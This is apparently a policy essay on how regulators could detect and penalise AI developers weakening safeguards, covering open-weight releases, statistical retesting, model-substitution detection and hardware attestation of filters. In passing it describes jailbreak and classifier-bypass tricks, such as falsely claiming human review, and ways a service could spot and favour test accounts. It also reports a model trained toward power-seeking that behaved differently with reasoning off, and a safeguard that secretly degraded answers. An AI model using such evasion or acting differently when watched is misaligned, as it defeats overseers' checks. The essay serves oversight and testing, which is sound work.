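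The June episode is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the government still forced it offline within three days of its release. But three days is too short for many customers to become dependent on a model, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The government and Anthropic were also already in conflict, as the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). An official on good terms with a developer might be slower to act against a model that businesses had used for two years.

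The objection is much stronger against market withdrawal than against revocation. A model that loses its lighter designation can stay on sale if the law does not require the developer to complete every new duty first. The developer would restore the old filter immediately and get, for example, 60 days to finish the additional tests and reports. Patients and programmers could keep using the model throughout, so officials would have less reason to hesitate.

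A smaller penalty can also deter more than a larger one if the regulator is more willing to impose it. Suppose a developer would lose 50 from revocation, but officials would revoke the designation after only one in ten of the rollbacks they detect. The developer's expected loss from a detected rollback is then 5. If officials instead imposed a freeze on new customers after four in five detected rollbacks, and the developer lost 12 from each freeze, the expected loss would be 9.6.

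The law could also make some revocations automatic. Under the sample condition for a biology classifier, the lighter designation ends if a changed filter fails two tests, although the developer could appeal. An automatic rule would protect developers from a hostile government, because officials could not invent a new standard for a company they disliked. It would work only for safeguards that a tester can measure, and someone would still need discretion to deal with unexpected dangers.

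Finally, a regulator could reduce customers' dependence on the model before a crisis. As a condition of the lighter designation, it could require the developer to keep ready the last version of the filter that passed its tests and a weaker model to handle blocked requests. The developer could rehearse the switch once a year so that hospitals and other customers learn in advance which of their tasks the weaker model cannot do.

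## When the developer releases the model's weights

A regulator can order a developer to restore an old filter only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, run it without the filter and pass it on. The regulator could still move the model to the heavier class, but this would change only the developer's legal duties and would not remove the copies people already had.

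*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that outside testers found an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies still work.

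Some of the heavier duties would still help after the developer releases the weights. If the developer had to evaluate the model and report serious incidents, hospitals and software companies might learn what to prepare for. But a duty to protect the weights against theft would be pointless.

The regulator could also impose duties on the people who modify the model. But *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that these people are numerous, diverse and spread around the world, and predicts that regulators will need to make the original developer reduce the risks from later modifications. The developer has to do most of that work before releasing the weights.

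### Safeguards meant to survive publication

For a few hundred dollars, people can remove the safeguards trained into a downloadable model, according to research reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that would be harder to remove.

The most durable safeguard so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological threats, and that one team's filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. That team's filter also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt at filtering, for gpt-oss, was ineffective.

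Filtering training data seems to work better for whole technical fields than for simple tendencies such as toxic language. Nobody yet knows how well it can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that a user gives it, for example in a scientific paper.

Other defences are meant to make a finished model resist modification. Casper and colleagues found that outside testers usually defeat these defences with much less effort than the inventors reported. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode. Researchers disagree about how to measure durability. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies it to 21 open-weight models. Even with such tests available, a regulator should be wary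 of a developer's own claim that its safeguards will last.

A lighter designation that relied on filtered training data could remain partly justified after the developer releases the weights, because the filtering made the model less capable. A designation that relied on a classifier would lose its justification, since publishing the classifier with the weights would prevent only some accidental misuse.

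Licence terms are no substitute for technical safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though Meta's licence prohibited military use. A person planning a crime is even less likely to obey a licence.

### Models that moved from closed to open

At least three well-known models were available only through their developers at first and became downloadable later. No regulator had given any of them a lighter designation.

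| Model | First offered | Weights published | Interval | Position at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | About 4 months | Behind GPT-4 from the start; Anthropic had since released Claude 3 |
| xAI's Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | About 12 months | xAI had since released Grok 3 and Grok 4 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026, to selected partners | 28 August 2026 | 2 weeks | Close to the best closed models |

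xAI published an early version of Grok-1 from before any training for conversation, so the download lacked whatever refusal training the hosted chatbot had. A regulator that had tested only the chatbot would have learned little about the model that people could now run themselves.

GLM-5.3 is the most worrying of the three because it was still close to the frontier when Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed it, released its weights. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that the model scored 60 on a general index of AI capability, at the same level as Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability had developed faster than the company had expected.

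Z.ai therefore held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring depend on whoever runs the model. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) observed that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved.

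### What each remedy could achieve

The simplest remedy is to require the developer to give notice before releasing the weights. This places little burden on the developer and lets the regulator test the model, warn defenders or use another power to stop the release.

A notice period of two weeks is probably too short. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about three weeks after each model's weights came out. The security firm Irregular reported its results for GLM-5.3 after two months. Thirty days might be enough if testers received the model on the first day.

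Prior approval is especially valuable for published weights because the harm from a bad release lasts longer. Suppose a bad release causes $1 million of harm a day. If the developer hosts the model and notices the problem after 30 days, the harm totals $30 million. If people keep using published copies for two years, it totals $730 million. Assume also that 1% of releases are bad, that a review catches half of those, and that each day of delay costs users $100,000. Reviewing the hosted release then justifies at most 1.5 days of delay, while reviewing the published weights justifies up to 36.5 days. This supports a careful review but not a permanent ban, which would lose all the benefits of publication.

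An approval requirement binds only developers within the regulator's jurisdiction. An American licensing rule would not have stopped Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. A developer could also publish without permission and accept the penalty. It could not hide the release, but only a large fine would deter a developer that was about to replace the model.

A waiting period would require the developer to host the model for some months before releasing its weights. During that time, the developer could watch how people misuse the model, and defenders could prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an assessment from Anthropic, provides some evidence that a head start helps. Anthropic gave trusted defenders its Claude Mythos Preview model less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has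 similar hacking abilities. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, although finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it.

Waiting is less useful against biological weapons, because society cannot fix weaknesses in people's immune systems in a few months. A fixed waiting period would also be too long for a weak model and too short for a very dangerous one. It seems best as a minimum for models with strong cyber capabilities, combined with an assessment.

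That assessment should assume that users will remove every safeguard they can. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends new tests whenever the release mode changes, and tests of the most dangerous version a capable attacker could make. Staff at Z.ai helped write the framework, which appeared about three months after GLM-5.3's weights were released. California's SB 1047 took a similar approach.

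OpenAI tested gpt-oss in this way before publishing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI accepted that publication could add some biological capability, but judged the increase small and released the model. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported comparable tests before release.

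A regulator could also require *financial security*, which is money the developer sets aside or insurance it buys to pay for later harm. US coal companies must post a bond before opening a surface mine, and the regulator can use the money to restore the land if the company doesn't. A bond for published weights could only compensate victims and make the developer think harder before releasing them, because the release can't be undone.

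Liability might be a weak deterrent because victims would have to trace the harm to the model. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in damage, and victims could prove the connection in one case in five, the developer's expected cost is only $1 million. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that liability gives companies an incentive to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. Financial security would still help if the developer might otherwise go bankrupt before paying victims.

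### The case for openness

Some safety research requires direct access to the weights, and outside researchers can check a developer's claims more thoroughly with that access. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model near the frontier.

Releasing the weights also helps competition and users. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company, and people can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries offer the specialised chips that AI uses. Smaller open models can run on ordinary servers elsewhere. Users also keep control, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy the way Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026.

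Closed models can also hinder legitimate security work. KIberblick mentions a commercial model that refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in his own project. Z.ai argued that small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed developers and their chosen partners. This is a good argument for giving defenders access, though registration could meet part of the need without giving attackers the weights.

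The EU AI Act already gives some providers lighter obligations for publishing their model's weights. Under Article 53(2), a provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare certain documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Gomes argues that restrictions may push people towards foreign providers and less supervised systems. This objection applies more strongly to restricting open models in general than to holding one developer to the terms of its lighter designation. But a regulator that blocked one model while similar ones were freely available would burden users for little gain in safety.

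A lasting ban would also be unfair to cautious developers. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One publishes its weights immediately, while the other hosts its model behind a filter and receives a lighter designation. Two years later both models are obsolete, but only the cautious company still has to keep its weights private. A developer that expected this might avoid the lighter designation and publish at the start.

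### Testing marginal risk on the date of release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the *marginal risk* of a release as the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A regulator could allow publication if the marginal risk is small on the day the developer wants to publish.

This test addresses much of the case for openness. Most models would pass eventually, because other developers catch up. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Z.ai published in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of a closed model from the previous December, and cyber capabilities that matched those of one from February. The test would also treat the cautious company and its rival alike, since a model's history of private weights would not count against it.

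The regulator would have to run the test separately for each danger, because a model that only matches other open models overall can still exceed them in one dangerous capability. GLM-5.3 tied with another open model, Kimi K3, on the general index, but CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

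The result also depends heavily on which existing models the regulator uses for comparison. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, just above Fable 5's 83.8. Releasing GLM-5.3 therefore seems to add very little compared with Fable 5's underlying capability. KIberblick similarly argues that an attacker who could afford the hardware for GLM-5.3, which needs at least 217 GB of memory, could also afford a $20 subscription to a closed model.

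An attacker wants answers that a closed model may refuse to give. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but this is the right comparison. When it considers closed models, the regulator should count only the help that an attacker can actually get from them. It should also consider that a developer can improve a closed model's filters later but can't update copies of weights it has already published.

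### Where the test fails

Small increases in danger can accumulate, as they can with filter changes. If each new open model is 10% more dangerous than the last, and the regulator considers 10% acceptable, the eighth release will be more than twice as dangerous as the model before the first. Each decision might look reasonable, because the previous model is already public and blocking the next one would prevent only the latest 10% increase. The regulator could limit the total increase over a year, or set a fixed limit on how dangerous any published model may be.

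One careless developer can also lower the standard for everyone by releasing a dangerous model's weights. Releasing a similar model then adds less risk, so cautious developers may do it too. OpenAI's policy of relaxing its safeguards in response to poorly protected rivals has a similar weakness. A ceiling would stop cautious developers from following, but this may protect few people if the first model remains available.

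Two equally capable models can pose different risks if one is cheaper or easier to run. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 rivalled two leading closed models at working independently on tasks while costing about half as much to run. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about twice as many attempts with it. A model that runs on a laptop could also be more dangerous than an equally capable one that needs a data centre.

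Finally, further training can improve a published model after the test. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its gains came from further training alone. A test of GLM-5.2 in June would have missed what Z.ai achieved two months later. Few outsiders have Z.ai's skills and computing power, but some governments and companies do. The regulator should therefore leave a margin for later improvement, although nobody knows how large it should be.

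Grok 2 would probably have passed a marginal-risk test in August 2025, because stronger open models such as DeepSeek's R1 had been available for months. GLM-5.3 would probably have failed on cybersecurity in August 2026. Z.ai could have applied again once another open model had caught up, or once defenders had fixed most of the flaws GLM-5.3 can find.

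## How an outsider can detect a weakened safeguard

While the developer still hosts the model, an outsider can look for a safeguard rollback by studying the model's answers, reading the developer's records, or examining the systems that run the model and its filters. Some rollbacks never show up in the answers, however many requests the outsider sends.

### What each kind of access reveals

Anyone with an account can send requests and see whether the model answers, refuses or falls back to a weaker model. The developer doesn't have to cooperate, and the tester learns what an attacker could get. But a tester can check only the routes that account can access. During the year when Anthropic's biology classifiers were not running on its human feedback platforms, someone testing the public service would presumably have found them working normally.

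The developer's records can include the classifier's version and threshold, the list of approved customers and how long it stores conversations. They can also show real misuse, which a test with invented requests cannot. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate the safety of each conversation just after responding. On Fable 5, these ratings flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the number of confirmed cases jumped after a filter update, a regulator would have good reason to investigate. Confirming cases takes work, though, because among a million conversations of which 100 are harmful, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false flags.

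Outsiders can learn the most when they have access to the systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave US and UK government testers versions of its models without any protection, documents on how the safeguards work, and the classifiers' scores. The testers found, for example, that falsely claiming a human had reviewed a request could get it past an early classifier. Scores can also reveal that a filter is weakening before it lets harmful requests through. If a filter blocks everything above 0.5 and its typical score for harmful requests drops from 0.9 to 0.6, it may still block every request an outside tester tries, but the lower scores show that it has become easier to evade.

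| Rollback | Tests from outside | Developer's records | Access to the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher filter threshold | Visible with enough requests | Visible in the settings log | Visible |
| Filter off on one route | Visible only with an account on that route | Visible if the log covers that route | Visible |
| Stronger fallback model | Sometimes visible in the answers | Visible | Visible |
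| More customers for a less filtered version | Invisible unless announced | Visible in the customer list | Visible in the account permissions |
| Shorter storage of conversations | Invisible | Visible in the storage policy | Visible |

Records are only as reliable as the company that keeps them, so a regulator would want to compare them with outside tests. Assessors working inside the company could check both.

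### Repeating a secret test

The simplest outside test is to send a fixed, secret set of harmful requests on the date of designation, save every result, and send the same requests again later. Because the requests have not changed, a difference in the results probably comes from the service.

The tester should compare the results request by request as well as in total. If a filter misses ten of 1,000 requests in both tests, but eight of the ten are different the second time, the miss rate is still 1% even though 16 outcomes have changed. The eight new misses might all concern the same virus. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. A changed outcome can also be an improvement, so somebody has to look at the requests concerned. The measure does not detect changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. If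 the developer switched to a stronger fallback model, every blocked request would still count as a fallback.

The tester should also try every setting that customers can choose. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model would seek more resources or power than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved almost exactly like a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than that copy. Readings of the model's internal state had also revealed the shift. Kaplan caused the change deliberately and was not testing a separate filter, but a regulator that tested only the default setting could miss a weakened safeguard in the same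 way.

### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a filter blocked 99% of harmful requests on the date of designation, and the regulator wants to know whether it now blocks only 95%. A one-sided 5% test with 80% power checks only for a decline. It has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if the filter still blocks 99%, and at least an 80% chance of detecting the drop if the filter now blocks 95%.

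Let *p*₀ be the old miss rate and *p*₁ the new one. The normal approximation, which treats the number of misses as following a bell curve, gives the number of requests as:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

With miss rates of 0.01 and 0.05, *n* is about 75. For a fall in blocking from 99.9% to 99.5%, it is about 775. Exact binomial calculations show that both numbers are too small:

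| Fall in blocking | Approximate size | True power at that size | Size needed | Alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 95% | 75 | 73% | 110 | 4 or more misses |
| 99.9% to 99.5% | 775 | 74% | 1,102 | 4 or more misses |

The approximation fails because misses come in whole numbers. With 75 requests, an alarm set at two misses would go off 17% of the time even if the filter were intact. The tester therefore has to set it at three, but a filter that blocks 95% of requests produces fewer than three misses in about 27% of tests. With the larger test sizes, the tester can set the alarm at four misses, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 2.5%.

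The stronger filter needs ten times as many requests because its misses are ten times rarer. Small declines also take many requests to detect, about 790 for a fall from 99% to 98% by the same approximation. With his set of 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points in how often his models refused.

An outsider can start with a published claim about the safeguard. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported Anthropic's claim that its new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the export controls "over 99%" of the time. A tester who knew the technique could have tried 110 varied examples of it to check whether the block rate had later fallen to 95%.

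These sample sizes depend on several assumptions:

- **The tester knows the old miss rate exactly.** If the tester has to estimate it from a separate sample of the same size, each sample needs about 220 requests instead of 75, again by the approximation.
- **The requests are independent.** Kaplan had another AI model write six versions of many of his questions, but he counted each group of six as one piece of evidence. A tester who rewords 20 requests to make 110 has much less evidence than the number suggests.
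- **Every user gets the same filter.** If the developer weakens the filter for only a tenth of its traffic, a fall from 99% to 95% there lowers the overall rate only to 98.6%. Detecting that takes about 4,300 requests.
- **The tester looks once.** Twelve monthly tests with fresh requests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm in about 26% of years.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check a model repeatedly while limiting the risk of a false alarm. One intended user is a regulator that has certified a model and can later reach it only as a customer does. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1, repeatedly bets that the model's current answers differ from those of the certified version, and raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the model hasn't changed,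 the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level.

Richter and colleagues tried this test on three open models after removing the models' safety training. With up to 2,000 samples, it detected even the least altered versions of a Llama model almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%. But they were measuring toxic language, and a regulator looking for a filter's rare misses would probably need more requests.

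### Why test sets age

Each time the tester sends the secret set, the developer receives the requests. A developer that routinely trains on blocked traffic may unintentionally train its next classifier on them. Suppose the tester replaces a third of a 1,000-request set every quarter, as in the sample condition for a biology classifier. If the classifier has learned to catch all 667 old requests but misses 5% of the 333 new ones, the tester counts about 17 misses, a rate of 1.7%, which is about a third of the true rate for unfamiliar requests.

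A tester can check whether a classifier has learned the test requests by reporting results for old and new requests separately. No misses among 667 old requests and 17 among 333 new ones would be strong evidence that it had. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. Testers can use the persistent set to compare versions and the fresh set to see how the classifier handles requests it hasn't seen.

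Test sets also go out of date because attackers find new ways to disguise requests and because dangerous knowledge changes. A worrying request may become harmless once a textbook answers it, and a newly published method may create dangerous questions that the set lacks. Experts have to review the old requests as well as write new ones. If they drop a request, they should remove it from the earlier results before comparing those with the new ones.

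### Why test accounts need ordinary treatment

The tester in the sample condition needs some ordinary accounts in case the developer applies a stricter filter to the official connection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) similarly warns that a company secretly serving a cheaper model could spot unusual test queries and send only those to the model it advertises.

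The tester should pay for ordinary accounts in the normal way and mix in harmless questions. Suppose the tester sends 500 requests through an official connection and 500 similar ones through ordinary accounts, and the safeguard misses ten, all on the ordinary accounts. If the developer treated both alike, the chance that all ten misses would be on the ordinary accounts is about 0.1%.

A careful developer bans accounts that keep asking about weapons, so an undercover tester could spread 110 harmful requests over 22 accounts, with five each. Any bans would then be useful evidence that the account checks work. But the tester would learn less about how the developer responds to one persistent attacker, so a few accounts should keep going until the developer bans them.

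A model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. Kaplan checked for this and found that answers to his most test-like questions changed no less than answers to the others, but he could not rule the problem out. Realistic requests reduce this risk and also make staff less likely to recognise the tester.

### Detecting a silent change of model

Testing a safeguard directly takes many dangerous requests, so an outsider could first check whether the model has changed. Researchers have developed easier ways to detect changes in the model behind an online service, mostly to catch companies that substitute cheaper models. None of their studies involved a lighter regulatory designation.

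In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from commercial services with answers from a trusted copy of the same model. Their statistical test checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against various alterations. When they applied it to services offering four of Meta's Llama models, 11 of 31 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

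A regulator could cheaply check for changes every hour on services that share the probabilities a model assigns to the most likely next words or pieces of words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded these probabilities. In the laboratory, their method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 to $332 for two older methods. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. No provider confirmed any of them. Two declined to give details and two others did not reply.

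Only 23% of the services surveyed shared these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that uses only the text of the answer. The test uses prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words, because a tiny change to the model can change which word it favors. It scored 0.9 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and cost $2.20 a year. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, it found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public announcement that it had redirected customers to another model.

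A company might use a different model for only some of its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be surprising from the advertised model, after allowing for differences in settings that affect all the answers. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 and took a few minutes of computing, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. In one combination, it never detected the substitution. It wrongly flagged services that used only the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. The method requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so an outsider could not use it on Fable 5.

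*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a way to check which model a service is using without access to its weights. The method asks the service for random numbers, because each model's answers are biased in a distinctive way. For pairs of models that differed enough, it detected a substitution 85% of the time on average when another model supplied 30% of the answers, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. A regulator with sample answers from the approved fallback model could use a similar method to check which model answers blocked requests.

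*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that model substitution was widespread among the unofficial resellers it audited. One service sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. But these methods are much better at catching a reseller that swaps models to save money than a developer that relaxes its own filter.

The main problem is that a developer can weaken a separate classifier without changing the model. The answers to "x" and to the request for random numbers would then stay the same, because neither request would trigger the classifier. The tests can also detect a change when nothing important has changed. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because of differences in numerical precision and software. A regulator could sensibly run such a test every hour and send its harmful requests whenever the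 test detects a change, but it would also have to send them on a regular schedule to catch changes to the classifier alone.

Several regulators and research groups could share the work. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests community-run "observatories" that collect answers from online models and publish them. This would work for harmless prompts, but a shared collection of questions about weapons would be dangerous and would not stay secret for long.

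### Proof that a filter ran

Instead of inferring from the answers that a filter is still in place, an outsider could ask for proof. With *hardware attestation*, a computer chip vouches for the software it is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents. It works as follows:

1. The developer loads the filter and its settings into an enclave, a protected part of the machine that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the filter.
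2. The software in the enclave passes the user's request to the agent and applies the filter before releasing the answer.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the filter's hash and a hash of the request and answer.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the filter's hash with the expected one.

Jin and colleagues simulated attacks that altered the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer, and the check caught every attempt. A regulator could record the hash of the approved filter in the designation. If the hardware's measurement included the settings, even a small change to the threshold would produce a different hash.

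The proof doesn't show whether the filter works well. Jin and colleagues used an existing filter, Llama Guard 3, which caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their tests, so a valid proof could accompany a dangerous answer. Their enclave also called Llama Guard through an outside service. The proof therefore covered the software that made the call, and the user still had to trust the company running the filter.

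*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a hash identifies good software only if auditors have examined the source code and can rebuild exactly the same program from it. Jin and colleagues meet this requirement by making the filter public, but attackers could then practise against their own copy. A regulator could instead examine a secret filter and keep the expected hash, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

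Everyone also has to trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signature ultimately depends on a key from the chip's manufacturer. In Jin and colleagues' system, the users trust Amazon, which runs the servers. A proof for one answer doesn't show that the developer filtered any other answer. To catch an unfiltered route like the one at Anthropic, the regulator would need proofs from every route, or customers' software would have to reject answers that lack a proof.

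The delays seem tolerable. The filter and the agent took 25% to 38% longer to run in the enclave, and producing each signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, mainly because the enclave needed more memory, but the difference was only about 18 cents an hour. The ratio would probably be much lower for a large developer that already uses expensive machines.

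Enclaves are a mature technology that phones use to protect fingerprints and cloud companies offer to business customers. Using them to prove that an AI filter ran is much less mature. Jin and colleagues demonstrated it in 2026 with a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, at a far smaller scale than a service with hundreds of millions of users. A purely mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it is still too slow. Chauvin and colleagues, in their work on log probabilities, cite a system that takes several minutes to prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

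### Fable 5's invisible safeguard

All the tests of blocking depend on the tester being able to tell when a safeguard has acted. Testers could not tell this with Fable 5's original restriction on developing advanced AI models, because it secretly weakened the answers. Fable 5 had no lighter designation, so the case shows only how hard it would be for a regulator to check such a safeguard.

Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original description of the hidden restriction from Anthropic's system card. The restriction's methods included rewriting the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and slightly adjusting its weights. Ready, a software developer, objected that after a bad answer he could not know whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or the restriction had taken effect.

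An outside tester would face the same difficulty. Suppose the full model solves 80% of a set of AI-development tasks and the weakened one solves 60%. The overall success rate is 60.2% if the safeguard acts on 99% of the tasks and 61% if it acts on 95%. Even a tester who knew all these rates in advance would need about 23,000 graded tasks to detect the difference with the same error rates as before. If the safeguard were visible, the tester could count the blocks and would need only 110 requests.

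Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." Making them robust takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because an attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it gets through. If the blocks are hidden, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which a novice may be unable to do.

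After complaints, Anthropic made the restriction visible and conceded that hiding it had been the wrong trade-off. Customers who connect their own software to the model would also receive a reason for each refusal. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new description on 11 June. Goldman reported that the company also warned users they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so the visible restriction may have blocked more honest users by mistake, at least for a time.

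Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity safeguards had been visible from the start, although they protect against more immediate dangers. Anthropic evidently thought those classifiers could withstand probing. This suggests that secrecy is most useful for safeguards that are not yet robust, which are also the ones a regulator most needs to check.

A regulator could avoid part of the trade-off by receiving information that the public does not. The developer could record every time a hidden safeguard acts and let the regulator look up the results for its own test accounts afterward. The regulator could then count blocks as easily as with a visible safeguard, and attackers would learn nothing. Anthropic's sharing of classifier scores with government testers suggests this is practical. However, independent researchers could not repeat the test, and ordinary users would still receive bad answers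 without knowing why.

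## The staff, access and powers regulators would need

A regulator needs staff to read the developer's logs, pay for the test accounts and decide what a rise in the miss rate means. If it grants lighter designations without enough staff, its conditions will deter very little, because developers will not expect anyone to check.

### The work for 20 models

A regulator that used the remedies above would have to:

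- keep a register of each designation's conditions and the facts behind them;
- sort the developers' notices of changes and spot-check their logs;
- retest the safeguards;
- investigate suspected rollbacks;
- decide whether to approve changes and whether to revoke a designation;
- defend its decisions in court.

Suppose a regulator supervises 20 designated models. As in the earlier example, each developer makes 300 safeguard changes a year, including 50 retrainings that it must report and ten changes that loosen safeguards and need approval. The regulator reads every report and spot-checks 30 other log entries per model. Its own testers use the same 3,000 secret requests for all 20 models and replace 1,000 of them every quarter. The times in the table are guesses.

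| Task | Number per year | Days each | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the register | 20 models | 5 | 100 |
| Read reports and spot-check logs | 1,600 | 0.5 | 800 |
| Run and interpret quarterly tests | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Write new test requests | 4,000 | 0.05 | 200 |
| Decide applications to loosen a safeguard | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Investigate suspected rollbacks | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Revoke designations and defend appeals | 2 | 300 | 600 |
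| Total | | | 4,100 |

If each person works 200 days a year, this comes to 20.5 people. Adding 40% for managers, computer systems and security brings the total to about 29.

METR's *Updates*, a list of work by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides some evidence on how long an investigation takes. It includes two three-week exercises. One METR employee tested part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and two researchers tested OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. They took 15 and 30 person-days, much less than the 200 in the table, but the companies cooperated. A regulator would also have to establish who changed a filter and when, give the developer a hearing, and produce evidence that would convince a court.

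The total depends heavily on the guesses. If reports, spot checks and applications took twice as long and there were ten investigations a year, the regulator would need about 48 people. If it wrote a separate set of test requests for each model, so that one leak could not spoil every test, it would need about 55. Sharing requests across models would take fewer staff, but the regulator should keep an unused reserve. Retesting a failed filter on one subject takes 1,000 new requests, which would take one expert 50 days to write.

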